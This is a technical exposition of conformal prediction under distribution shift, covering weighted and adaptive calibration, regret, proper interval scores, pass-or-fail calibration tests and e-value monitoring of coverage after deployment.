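Isaev, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration*, analyse weighted CQR when the density ratio is known and bounded. They measure how far coverage at individual inputs strays from 1 − α once the training and calibration sets are fixed. Part of the error comes from the fitted quantiles, which can be accurate on average for the old inputs but poor where the new ones concentrate. Weighting the calibration set does not refit the model, and their bound on the average error multiplies the part from the fitted quantiles by the largest weight.

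The rest of the error comes mainly from the finite calibration set. With m calibration cases, its leading term is proportional to

√((1 + χ²)/m)

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average squared weight minus 1. The effective calibration size is therefore m/(1 + χ²). For the two sites, 1 + χ² is 1.36, which gives the same 735 effective cases per 1,000 as before. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, also finds that the largest weight is not what determines how reliable a particular calibration set is. The relevant quantity combines the chi-squared divergence with the average weight in the part of the new population, a share α, where the weights are largest.

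Isaev and colleagues prove that better calibration cannot remove this loss in general. In their simplest construction, all new cases have the same input value, which only one in 1 + χ² calibration cases shares. For 90 percent intervals and a large enough calibration set, every method of choosing the threshold has a worst-case expected coverage error of at least 0.031 × √((1 + χ²)/m). The weighted method's error is at most 1.5 times the same square root. With m = 1,000 calibration cases and χ² = 3, these limits are 0.2 and 9.5 percentage points. They scale the same way but are too far apart to give a precise estimate of the error. A large-sample formula gives an error of about 1.5 points for the weighted method in this construction.

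The loss is greater if new cases take several input values and each value needs its own threshold. With 25 equally common values and the same χ², 1,000 calibration cases provide only about 10 for each value.

Their simulation used an outcome whose mean and spread varied with a single input. Weighted CQR kept its marginal coverage under the shift, while unweighted CQR covered too few outcomes. More training data reduced the errors in interval width and conditional coverage when a neural network estimated the quantiles, but the errors stopped falling when the quantiles were modeled as straight lines, which could not fit the true curve.

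### Adjusting the level after each outcome

Weights cannot correct for a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. When cases arrive in sequence and their outcomes soon become known, the misses themselves can guide the correction. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miscoverage rate α with a working level that changes after every outcome:

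α_next = α_now + γ(α − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. The next interval uses the (1 − α_next)-quantile of the calibration scores, which can come from a moving window of recent cases. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises the level by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

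The working level can fall below 0, where the interval is infinite by convention, or rise above 1, where it is empty. An infinite interval cannot miss, so the level rises at the next step, and an empty interval always misses, so the level falls. Because each step is smaller than γ, the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

Let M be the number of misses in T steps, starting from level α₁. Adding up all the updates gives

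α_(T+1) = α₁ + γ(αT − M)

and therefore M − αT = (α₁ − α_(T+1))/γ. Since the final level lies between −γ and 1 + γ,

|M/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

This proof requires no assumptions about the data. With γ = 0.005 and α₁ = 0.1, the bound is 0.18 after 1,000 steps and 0.018 after 10,000.

The bound looks weak at 1,000 steps because it covers deviations in the miss rate in both directions. The limit is tighter in the dangerous direction, where misses exceed the expected αT. The excess is at most (α₁ + γ)/γ, which is 21 here, so the miss rate after 1,000 steps is at most 12.1 percent.

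With a larger step, the intervals adjust faster but are less stable. The table uses a 90 percent target and a starting level of 0.1. The last column applies when the data do not change and the calibration quantiles are exact.

| Step size γ | Most misses above the expected number | Misses in a row before an infinite interval | Standard deviation of coverage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 101 | 112 | 0.7 |
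| 0.005 | 21 | 23 | 1.5 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 3 | 4.7 |

Gibbs and Candès chose a step size of 0.005 because it kept the level fairly stable while still following the shifts in their data. Based on their theory, larger steps should work better where the distribution changes faster, but the speed of change is rarely known in advance.

"Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift" tested intervals with an adaptive level on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, using the previous 1,250 trading days for forecasts and calibration scores. Averaged over 500-day windows, the adaptive intervals' coverage varied no more than it would if each day had an independent 10 percent chance of a miss. With a fixed level, coverage strayed far from 90 percent for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The four stocks in the main comparison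 were chosen because the fixed level clearly failed on them, so the benefit on those stocks is larger than is typical.

### Why a long-run average is not enough

The useless strategy described earlier, nine infinite intervals for every empty one, also achieves 90 percent coverage in the long run. Adaptive conformal inference can behave almost the same way. If the model is so poor that every finite interval misses, the working level settles into a cycle of one miss and nine infinite intervals, and the long-run bound still holds.

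One reply is to measure regret as well as coverage. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, consider intervals that extend by a chosen radius on either side of a prediction. The pinball loss compares this radius with the smallest one that would have covered the outcome. Regret is the total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed radius in hindsight. Suppose every outcome needs a radius of 1 hour and the largest possible radius is 10 hours. A forecaster that uses a radius of 10 in nine steps out of ten and 0 in the other has a loss of 0.9 per step, while a constant radius of 1 has no loss. The forecaster's regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, whereas adaptive conformal inference with a well-chosen step size keeps regret to the order of √T.

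Low regret and correct coverage do not generally imply each other. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) looks for stronger regret conditions that guarantee coverage, including within groups. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) proves that long-run coverage follows if linearised regret grows slowly enough and the scores don't grow too fast.

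A method can have low regret over the whole sequence and still perform badly for part of it. If the required radius is 1 for the first half of the data and 100 for the second, the best fixed radius is a poor standard for at least one half. Bhatnagar and colleagues therefore limit regret over every time window. Their method starts a new learner at each step, gives each learner a limited lifetime, and combines the active ones according to their recent performance. In tests on time series and images, it had better coverage within short windows and smaller prediction sets than earlier methods. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up by Gibbs and Candès, combines several step sizes instead.

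Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) measure coverage more directly in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*. At each step, they take the probability, given all past data, that the next outcome falls inside the interval. They then add up the absolute differences between these probabilities and 1 − α. For the alternating forecaster, the difference is 0.1 when the interval is infinite and 0.9 when it is empty. The average difference stays at 0.18, even though long-run coverage is perfect.

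DriftOCP keeps the correction fixed for a period, then recalculates it from that period's scores and makes the next period three times as long. After every outcome, it compares the number of outcomes that fell inside their intervals with the expected number, over every recent stretch of the current period. If the gap is too large to be due to chance, the method starts again with short periods. With N abrupt changes in T steps, the total coverage error is of the order √((N + 1)T), ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method that uses only past scores can do better in the worst case. This result assumes that the cases are independent and that the scores come from a model trained on separate data.

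The restart threshold in the proof is too high for practical use. For a period starting at step 9,841, even an unbroken run of misses would have to last more than 7,500 steps to trigger a restart. A safety application would need a much lower threshold, which would cause more false alarms.

Strict control of the long-run average also has a drawback when the data distribution stays the same. Over 10,000 independent cases, the number of misses from perfect 90 percent intervals has a standard deviation of 30. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.005 allows at most 21 more misses than expected, so it has to widen intervals in response to chance misses. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, determine when this drawback is unavoidable. They require the gap between the observed miss rate and α to shrink at least as fast as T^(−β) on any data. For β up to 1/2,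 a method can meet this requirement and still match the order of split conformal prediction's coverage error on independent data, by following split conformal prediction except when the limit is about to be broken. For larger β, the error must grow faster. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step has β = 1, for which no method can make its average coverage error shrink to zero in the worst case.

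### Dependent data and late outcomes

Exchangeability can fail even when the distribution never changes, because consecutive outcomes are often related. For example, if prediction intervals miss 2 percent of power cuts in calm weeks and 26 percent in stormy ones, and a third of all cuts happen in stormy weeks, the average miss rate is 10 percent, but the misses cluster in the stormy weeks. A calibration set from a calm month would also give intervals that are too narrow for a stormy month.

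Dai, Wu and Politis (2026), in *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, remove the dependence between outcomes before calibrating. In a Markov process of order p, the distribution of the next outcome given the past depends only on the last p outcomes. Their method estimates this distribution for each outcome and, like the percentile method described earlier, converts the outcome into its percentile in that distribution. If the estimated distributions were exact, the percentiles would be independent, however strongly the outcomes were related. The method calibrates on the percentiles and converts the result back into an interval for the next outcome.

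Dai and colleagues bound the coverage error for processes in which dependence fades quickly over time. A version of their method that leaves out each outcome when estimating its own percentile barely improved coverage but made interval lengths more consistent. Both versions assume that the process does not change, so they address dependence but not drift.

*HealthMamba* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) predicts visits to healthcare facilities in California, New York, Texas and Florida, using a network that links nearby areas. It fits quantile intervals and widens them by a constant computed from held-out data. Compared with the best of 13 earlier methods, it improved prediction accuracy by about 6.0 percent and uncertainty estimates by about 3.5 percent. These figures do not isolate the effect of calibration, because the system also combines several training losses. Yu and colleagues want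 forecasts that stay reliable during pandemics and hurricanes, but a constant computed from ordinary weeks cannot guarantee coverage then.

Adaptive methods could respond to an emergency, but only as fast as outcomes arrive. Suppose a system makes 10 predictions a day and receives each outcome 30 days later. If the spread of outcomes doubles, as in the first example, about 75 of the next 300 intervals will miss the outcome, instead of 30, before the system can adjust. Step-by-step updating is of little use for outcomes that take years to observe, such as five-year survival. Weighting for covariate shift remains possible because it needs only the new inputs.

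A simpler form of the adaptive method adjusts the correction itself, by Q_next = Q_now + η(miss − α), where η is a step size in the units of the score and miss is 1 for an outcome outside the interval and 0 otherwise. This update can be made even when the exact outcome is unknown, as long as it is clear whether the outcome fell outside the interval. For example, if a battery is sized to the predicted upper bound, a log that stops when the battery runs out still shows that the power cut exceeded that bound.

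*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies weaker feedback for classifiers. Its method chooses among K candidate thresholds, and its expected coverage over T steps falls short of the target by at most (2√(ln K) + 1)/T^(1/3). With 100 thresholds, this bound is about 25 percentage points after 10,000 steps and 5 points after a million.

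## Testing calibration and coverage before deployment

Before deployment, designers test their intervals on labelled cases that they did not use for fitting or calibration. They compute the observed coverage, the mean width, and separate miss rates for outcomes above and below the intervals. The separate rates would show the problem with the Gaussian intervals for exponential power cuts, whose misses all lie above the upper end.

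### Proper scores

A model can reach 90 percent coverage by giving infinite intervals for nine cases in ten, but anyone who checks the mean width will notice. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trick that passes checks of both coverage and mean width. Suppose 60 percent of patients recover within 4 years of a treatment and 80 percent within 5. One doctor gives every patient an interval of 0 to 4 years. Another gives a random three quarters of patients an interval of 0 to 5 years and tells the rest that they will recover immediately. Both doctors have 60 percent coverage, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, but the second doctor's intervals have a mean width of 3.75 years, compared with 4 for the first.

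The trick works only where higher coverage requires little extra width. In a simulation with errors clustered around two values, it reduced the mean width of 80 percent intervals from 21.9 to 21.3 with no loss of coverage. It would not help with the exponential power cuts, where replacing 5 percent of the intervals with empty ones would raise the mean width of a 90 percent interval starting at zero from 2.30 to 2.80 hours. As a safeguard, Min and colleagues propose running a method several times on the same input and measuring how much the interval changes. They also warn against retraining a model several times and reporting only the run with the narrowest intervals.

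The interval score, introduced earlier as a training loss, exposes this trick. Lower scores are better:

score = (upper − lower) + (2/α) × (distance from the interval to the outcome)

The interval score for a 90 percent interval is its width plus 20 for each hour by which the outcome falls outside it. If the predicted interval for a power cut runs from 0.5 to 3.0 hours, a cut of 2.6 hours falls inside and scores 2.5, while a cut of 3.4 hours falls outside and scores 2.5 + 20 × 0.4 = 10.5. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) splits such scores into parts for width, overprediction and underprediction, which are 2.5, 0 and 8 for the 3.4-hour cut.

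The second doctor does badly on this score. At a nominal level of 60 percent, each year by which the recovery time falls outside the interval adds 5 to the score. For a patient who recovers after 3 years, the first doctor scores 4 and the second averages 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 15 = 7.5. The second doctor's average is worse for every patient who takes more than about ten weeks to recover.

A score is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true one. According to *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), the main purpose of such scores is to encourage honest probabilities. The interval score is proper for the interval from the α/2-quantile to the (1 − α/2)-quantile, so it is unsuitable for judging intervals with other endpoints. For the exponential power cuts, the narrowest 90 percent interval has a worse expected score (4.30) than the wider equal-tailed one (3.97). A single infinite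 interval also makes the average score infinite. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) averages the score over finite intervals and reports the share of infinite ones separately.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, evaluates a whole predicted distribution. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) gives its relation to the pinball loss, which amounts to

CRPS = 2 × ∫ ρ_τ(y, q_τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

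The CRPS gives every quantile level equal weight, so errors in the far tail hardly affect it. For the exponential power cuts, the true distribution has an expected CRPS of 0.50 hours and the Gaussian has about 0.53, a difference of 5 percent. Yet the expected pinball loss of the Gaussian 0.999-quantile is almost three times that of the true 0.999-quantile. A designer who needs a high quantile should therefore compare models by the pinball loss at that level.

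### How strong the evidence of a shortfall is

Suppose that 90 percent intervals cover 87 percent of test outcomes, about the shortfall that *PRecover 1.0* reported for one of its two sets of cloud predictions. If the cases are independent and true coverage is 90 percent, the number of misses in N cases follows a binomial distribution with mean 0.1N and standard deviation √(0.09N). With 100 cases, 13 misses are one standard deviation above the expected 10, and at least that many occur by chance about 20 percent of the time. With 1,000 cases, 130 misses are 3.2 standard deviations above the expected 100, and at least that many occur by chance only about 0.1 percent of the time.

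Correlated cases weaken this evidence. If the 1,000 power cuts came from 100 storms with ten cuts each, and misses within a storm had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, and the shortfall would be only 1.9 standard deviations.

For conformal intervals, the calibration set adds its own variation. All test intervals use the same correction Q, so an unlucky calibration set affects every one of them. The resulting coverage follows a Beta distribution, and Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derived what this implies for a finite number of test cases. Suppose that there are n calibration cases, that Q is the k-th smallest score, and that h of the first m test outcomes were hits. The next score is equally likely to fall into any of the n + m + 1 gaps around the earlier scores, and k + h of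 these gaps lie below Q. The next outcome is therefore a hit with probability

(k + h) / (n + m + 1)

With 1,000 calibration cases, k is 901 and the first test outcome is a hit with probability 90.0 percent. After only 80 hits in the first 100 test cases, the probability falls to 981/1,101, or 89.1 percent, because the misses suggest that Q is too small. The total number of hits follows a beta-binomial distribution, and the standard deviation of observed coverage is approximately

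√(α(1 − α) × (1/m + 1/n))

With 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test cases, the standard deviation of measured coverage is 1.34 percentage points, rather than the 0.95 given by the binomial formula. The 3-point shortfall is therefore 2.2 standard deviations, and a shortfall at least that large occurs by chance just under 2 percent of the time.

The binomial test gives strong evidence that this particular set of intervals, with its fixed Q, has coverage below 90 percent. There is weaker evidence from the beta-binomial test, which checks for a problem with the method itself, such as a programming error or a failure of exchangeability. A designer deciding whether to deploy the system needs the binomial result, because low coverage exposes users to the same risk whether it comes from a programming error or from chance.

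The beta-binomial distribution is useful for checking code. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends splitting the data into calibration and test sets many times and comparing the average coverage with its expected value. With a 90 percent target and 100 splits into 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test cases, the average has a standard deviation of 0.13 points, so an average of 89.5 percent would probably indicate a bug. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the beta-binomial distribution for such splits.

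Checking coverage on a random split of the data provides little evidence of how the system will perform in use. Coverage depends only on the ranks of the scores, and random splitting makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable, so correct code would pass this check even if next year's data were completely different. A test on cases from later dates or new sites can reveal such differences.

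Marques also calculated how many calibration cases are enough to bring the coverage of a 90 percent interval close to its nominal level. With 128 cases, coverage has a 95 percent chance of being within 5 percentage points of that level. The same chance of being within 1 point takes 3,448 cases, and being within half a point takes 13,821.

### Checks across many levels

A quantile reliability plot shows, for each level τ, the share of test outcomes at or below the predicted τ-quantile. If the model is calibrated on average, the points lie close to the diagonal. If the predicted distributions are too narrow, the points lie above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high levels. If all the predicted quantiles are too low, every point lies below the diagonal.

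The percentile method described earlier converts each outcome into its percentile u in the predicted distribution. This step is called the probability integral transform (PIT). A histogram of these percentiles is flat if the predictions are calibrated, U-shaped if the distributions are too narrow, humped if they are too wide, and sloping if they are biased. For the Gaussian model of exponential power cuts, the histogram would be empty below 0.16, because even a cut of zero length is only one standard deviation below the mean.

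An even histogram doesn't show that a model uses its inputs well. A forecaster who ignored the site and always predicted the combined distribution of town and rural power cuts would also get one.

The choice of checks depends on what the model predicts:

| Check | Predictions required |
|---|---|
| Observed coverage, width, miss rate in each tail, interval score | Two quantiles |
| Pinball loss and miss rate of a one-sided bound | One quantile |
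| Reliability plot | One quantile for each point on the plot |
| PIT histogram, CRPS | The full distribution |
| Classifiers that predict misses | Two quantiles, plus the inputs |

A network that predicts many closely spaced quantiles allows approximate versions of the checks that require a full distribution, such as the probability integral transform (PIT). A conformal interval has only two endpoints, so the PIT can't be computed for it.

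### A pass-or-fail test for overconfidence

Someone still has to decide whether a model's calibration scores and plots are good enough. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) argues that a deployment specification needs a pass-or-fail result with a controlled rate of false rejections. Testing many levels separately makes this rate hard to control. Ten independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of rejecting a good model, have about a 40 percent chance of at least one false rejection. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent among the tests, but because coverage counts at neighbouring levels are closely related, it requires stronger evidence than necessary to reject a model.

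Valentin's main alternative tests all levels at once. It folds each percentile u around its midpoint:

v = |2u − 1|

An outcome lies inside the central interval with nominal coverage λ exactly when v is at most λ. The share of v values up to λ is therefore the observed coverage at that level. For N independent test cases and a significance level a, which is the accepted chance of rejecting a calibrated model, the test passes if at every λ

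observed coverage ≥ λ − √(ln(1/a) / (2N)) − ε

With N = 365 and a = 0.05, the square root is 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points. The test rejects only intervals that cover too little, because intervals that are too wide are inefficient but not dangerous. The tolerance ε, typically 1 to 5 points, allows for errors too small to matter in practice. Without it, the test would reject almost any model given a large enough test set.

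Running the test separately on groups of cases with similar predicted uncertainty can also reveal a model that is overconfident when it predicts little uncertainty and too cautious otherwise. A simpler version needs only two quantiles. It groups cases by interval width and uses a binomial test in each group.

Valentin applied these tests to forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at one weather station in 2016. For each of 365 days, a linear model fitted to the previous 30 days predicted a Gaussian distribution.

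| Test at a = 0.05 | No tolerance | Tolerance of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage at 18 levels with Bonferroni correction | fail | pass |
| Folded test for overconfidence | pass | pass |
| Two-sided test of the unfolded percentiles | fail | fail |

Valentin concludes that the intervals are wide enough for safety purposes and attributes the failure of the unfolded test to a small bias in the predicted mean, but a constant bias is an unlikely explanation. The test's p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 10 points. With an average predicted standard deviation of 3.2 °C, a constant bias would have to be about 0.8 °C to produce that gap, but the average forecast was within about 0.1 °C of the average temperature. Skewed errors could produce such a gap without any bias in the mean, if many small errors in one direction offset a few large ones in the other.

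The forecasts also passed when Valentin split them into three groups by predicted uncertainty. But with about 122 days per group, the observed coverage of a 90 percent interval has a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, so a moderate shortfall in one group could easily go unnoticed.

Folding discards the direction of the errors, so a biased model can pass. Suppose outcomes are on average 0.3 standard deviations higher than a Gaussian model predicts. Central interval coverage falls by at most 2.2 points, well within the 6.4 points allowed for 365 cases. But 8.9 percent of outcomes exceed the predicted 0.95-quantile instead of 5 percent. With unfolded percentiles, the gap would be about 12 points, far above the two-sided threshold of 7.1. Valentin presents this insensitivity to bias as deliberate, for cases where only interval width matters. It is a serious weakness if a decision depends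 on a one-sided bound, such as one on stopping distance.

The folded test is also lenient at high coverage levels because it allows the same 6.4-point deviation at every level. A 95 percent interval could cover only 88.6 percent of outcomes and still pass, even though it would miss more than twice as many outcomes as it should. A binomial test of the 95 percent interval alone would reject coverage below about 93 percent. This helps explain the weather results, since the separate coverage tests failed at several high levels.

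Finally, a model passes whenever the data fail to show that it is overconfident. With 20 test cases, the formula allows a shortfall of 27 points, so a designer could pass a bad model by collecting less data. Even with 1,000 cases, a binomial test with a 2-point tolerance would accept 90 percent intervals that contain only 870 of the outcomes, because 870 is within chance variation of 880. A stricter specification would require evidence that coverage is adequate. To show with 95 percent confidence that coverage is above 88 percent, the intervals would need to contain about 897 of the 1,000 outcomes.

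If a model fails, Valentin suggests increasing all its predicted variances until it passes. This uses the test cases as calibration data, so the designer needs new cases to test the adjusted model.

### Predicting the misses

Grouping cases by predicted uncertainty cannot reveal uneven coverage when all intervals have the same width. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) instead train a classifier to predict from the inputs whether an interval will contain the outcome. If coverage is 90 percent at every input, no classifier can do better on average than predicting a 90 percent chance every time. If a classifier does better on new cases, coverage must vary with the inputs.

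Their measure, the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT), is the average loss of the constant prediction minus that of the classifier. With squared error as the loss and a perfect classifier, it equals the average squared gap between coverage at each input and the nominal level. Braun and colleagues recommend a version called L₁-ERT, which estimates the average absolute gap. It needs the classifier to predict only whether coverage at an input is above or below the nominal level. Each hit or miss then contributes

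hit − (1 − α) if the classifier predicts coverage above 1 − α, and (1 − α) − hit if it predicts coverage below

where "hit" is 1 for an outcome inside the interval and 0 for one outside. For the constant-width intervals in the two-site example, a classifier that distinguishes the sites gives an average of 0.5 × (0.98 − 0.90) + 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.82) = 0.08, so coverage is typically 8 points away from its nominal level.

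A weaker classifier can only lower the expected value of ERT, so the estimate is conservative. The classifier must not train on the cases used to evaluate it, so Braun and colleagues use cross-validation. They divide the test set into five parts and predict each part with a classifier trained on the other four. ERT can also measure undercoverage and overcoverage separately.

The newer measure was compared with older ones on simulated data with eight inputs, only one of which affected the spread of the outcome. One set of intervals had constant width, and the other ran between the true conditional quantiles. The table shows results for 1,500 test cases at a nominal level of 90 percent. A slab is a slice of the input space between two parallel planes, and the search for the worst slab considers only those with at least a tenth of the cases.

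| Measure | Constant-width intervals | True quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| L₁-ERT | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Average coverage gap over clusters of similar inputs | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Coverage in the worst cluster | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Coverage in the worst slab | 74.0% | 79.0% |

The true average gaps were 9.8 points and zero, so only ERT distinguished the two cases clearly. The clusters mixed cases with different values of the one input that mattered, which averaged out the differences in coverage. The slab search looks for the lowest coverage among many slices, and some slices have low coverage by chance, so it reported a problem even with perfect intervals. It was still unreliable with 50,000 test cases. Clusters can work well with a single input, and an analyst who knew which input mattered could have grouped cases by it.

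The L₁-ERT estimate also depends on the choice of classifier. On eight real datasets, Braun and colleagues expressed each estimate as a percentage of the highest one for that dataset. The average was 73 percent for the best classifier, a neural network pretrained on tabular data, and 69 percent for LightGBM, which is much faster on CPUs. Clustering averaged 34 percent.

Braun and colleagues also used ERT to rank 13 conformal methods. The table shows their results for five of these methods, averaged over six datasets with a single numerical outcome. Widths are relative to those of constant-width intervals on the same dataset.

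| Method | L₁-ERT (points) | Relative width |
|---|---|---|
| Errors scaled by predicted standard deviation | 2.8 | 0.99 |
| C-PCP | 3.7 | 1.29 |
| Highest predicted density | 4.4 | 0.90 |
| CQR | 5.4 | 0.97 |
| Constant width | 7.2 | 1.00 |

C-PCP builds its prediction sets around simulated outcomes and compares each score with scores simulated for the same input. CQR had more even coverage than constant-width intervals on five of the six datasets but ranked eleventh overall. A version of the older scaled method ranked first, although Romano and colleagues had found that method's intervals wider than CQR's. CQR did much better in a simulation with one input, where its L₁-ERT was 1.5 points, against 7.6 for constant-width intervals. This suggests that CQR did worse on the real datasets because its quantile estimates were inaccurate, which a uniform correction cannot fix.

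Zhou and colleagues also train a classifier on hits and misses, but they average the absolute gap between its predicted probabilities and the nominal level. Errors in those probabilities make this index positive even when coverage is uniform, so it is better suited to comparing methods than to measuring how uneven coverage is. In four simulated settings, they ranked nine interval methods by the index and by true conditional coverage. The rankings agreed well, with weighted correlations between 0.78 and 0.90. Ranking by the index recovered 92 percent of the three best methods when the spread varied with the inputs, but only 58 percent in a simple linear setting where several methods were almost equally good.

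A low ERT does not prove that coverage is even, because a classifier can find only patterns in the test data, and no finite test set can rule out every local failure. The classifier also misses random empty intervals, because the inputs don't predict them. In tests by Min and colleagues, using such intervals even improved conditional coverage. Adding the interval's width to the classifier's inputs would let it detect them.

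The average gap can also be small when the intervals fail badly for a few patients. If the intervals missed every outcome for 1 percent of patients and covered 90.9 percent for the rest, overall coverage would be 90 percent and the average gap only 1.8 points. The classifier's predictions for individual patients are more informative here because they can show which patients the intervals fail, if the test set contains enough of them.

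## Monitoring coverage after deployment

A test before deployment is run once on a fixed set of cases, but after deployment outcomes keep arriving, and an operator wants to know on any given day whether coverage has dropped. Repeating an ordinary test every day makes false alarms likely. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, applied each day to that day's outcomes, has a 79 percent chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days and a 99 percent chance within 90. If the operator instead tests all outcomes so far, false alarms build up more slowly because successive results are more alike, but one is still certain to occur eventually if the testing never stops. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, add that a simple correction for the number of tests is too conservative because it ignores how closely the results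 are related.

### Evidence that allows continuous checking

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a hypothesis, with an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. To monitor coverage, Valentin multiplies together one ratio for each outcome: its probability under a suspected lower coverage, divided by its probability under the nominal coverage. Suppose that an operator of 90 percent intervals wants to detect a rise in misses from 10 to 20 percent. The evidence starts at 1 and changes as follows:

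after a miss: × 0.20/0.10 = 2

after a hit: × 0.80/0.90 = 8/9

If the miss rate is still 10 percent, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. The evidence then behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game, which is why statisticians call this approach testing by betting. If the miss rate has risen to 20 percent, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(8/9) = 0.0444

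per outcome. A hundredfold increase therefore takes ln 100 / 0.0444, or about 104 outcomes on average. Individual waits vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 74 outcomes.

The monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/a, where a is the accepted chance of ever raising a false alarm. Ville's inequality guarantees this rate:

P(evidence ever reaches 1/a, if coverage is adequate) ≤ a

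A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 unit of money and stops on reaching 100 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of getting there, because the expected payout cannot exceed the stake. The same bound holds for the monitor, however long it runs and however often the operator checks it.

The bound assumes that each interval has at most a 10 percent chance of missing, given everything observed before it. The outcomes need not be independent, but this condition is stricter than 90 percent marginal coverage. In the earlier weather example, intervals with an average miss rate of 10 percent missed 26 percent of power cuts in stormy weeks. During a long stormy spell, the evidence would grow a hundredfold in about 50 outcomes. The alarm would be correct about coverage during the storms, even though average coverage would not have changed.

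The suspected miss rate affects how quickly the monitor detects a problem, but not the false-alarm bound. The table shows the average number of outcomes needed for a hundredfold increase.

| Actual miss rate | Monitor built for 15% | Monitor built for 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 376 | 1,194 |
| 20% | 130 | 104 |
| 30% | 56 | 37 |

An operator who doesn't know what to expect can run both monitors and average their evidence, since an average of e-values is also an e-value. Averaging at most halves the better monitor's evidence. At a miss rate of 20 percent, the average wait rises from 104 outcomes to at most about 119.

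Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, instead adjust the multiplier as outcomes arrive. For 90 percent intervals, it is

1 + b × (miss − 0.1)

where "miss" is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. The monitor above is the special case b = 10/9. Their method chooses b from earlier outcomes only, making it larger when the observed miss rate is well above 10 percent and zero when it is at or below 10 percent. The false-alarm bound holds under any kind of shift that keeps the miss probability within the limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas test the average risk since deployment, which can stay low for some time after a change if the system worked well before it.

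Timans and colleagues tested their monitor on about 12,000 recordings from a naval gas turbine whose compressor gradually wore out. They trained a random forest on the healthy state and used intervals of constant width, so misses increased with wear. Their monitor had the shortest detection delays among those with a false-alarm guarantee. Comparing the observed miss rate directly with the limit caused false alarms, especially when the rate was calculated over a short recent window.

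### Allowing for an unlucky calibration set

With 1,000 calibration cases, nearly half of all calibration sets produce 90 percent conformal intervals whose true coverage is slightly below 90 percent. If it is 89 percent, the hypothesis of at most 10 percent misses is false from the first day, even if nothing has changed. With the fixed multipliers of 2 and 8/9, the chance of ever reaching a hundredfold increase can then be as high as 3 percent instead of 1 percent. A monitor that learns its multipliers could eventually raise an alarm over this harmless difference.

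The remedy is to test a weaker hypothesis, such as a miss rate of at most 12 percent. A miss then multiplies the evidence by 0.20/0.12 and a hit by 0.80/0.88. At a true miss rate of 20 percent, the evidence takes about 178 outcomes to grow a hundredfold, instead of 104.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow for uncertainty about the original risk, before any change. They calculate an upper confidence limit for that risk from held-out cases and a lower limit for the current risk that remains valid under continuous checking. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. For example, if intervals missed 110 of 1,000 held-out cases, a 97.5 percent upper limit for the original miss rate is about 13.1 percent. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the monitor would raise an alarm only once the lower limit for the current miss rate exceeded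 about 15.1 percent. The held-out cases must be separate from the calibration set, because the correction fixes the number of misses there in advance.

### A robot that misjudges its position

Valentin applied an e-value monitor to a robot moving among beacons at known positions. Software estimated the robot's location from noisy distance measurements and represented the uncertainty with 500 possible positions. The software did not account for the robot's slight drift in one direction. At each step, the monitor picked a random direction, computed a 90 percent interval for the robot's position along it, and recorded whether the true position fell inside. Successive positions are closely related, which would invalidate an ordinary binomial test but not the e-value monitor.

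Valentin ran 20 trials of 500 steps at each of three drift strengths, with an alarm threshold of 20.

| Drift | Runs with an alarm | Median step of first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half of baseline | 0 of 20 | none |
| Baseline | 3 of 20 | about 330 |
| Twice baseline | 9 of 20 | about 143 |

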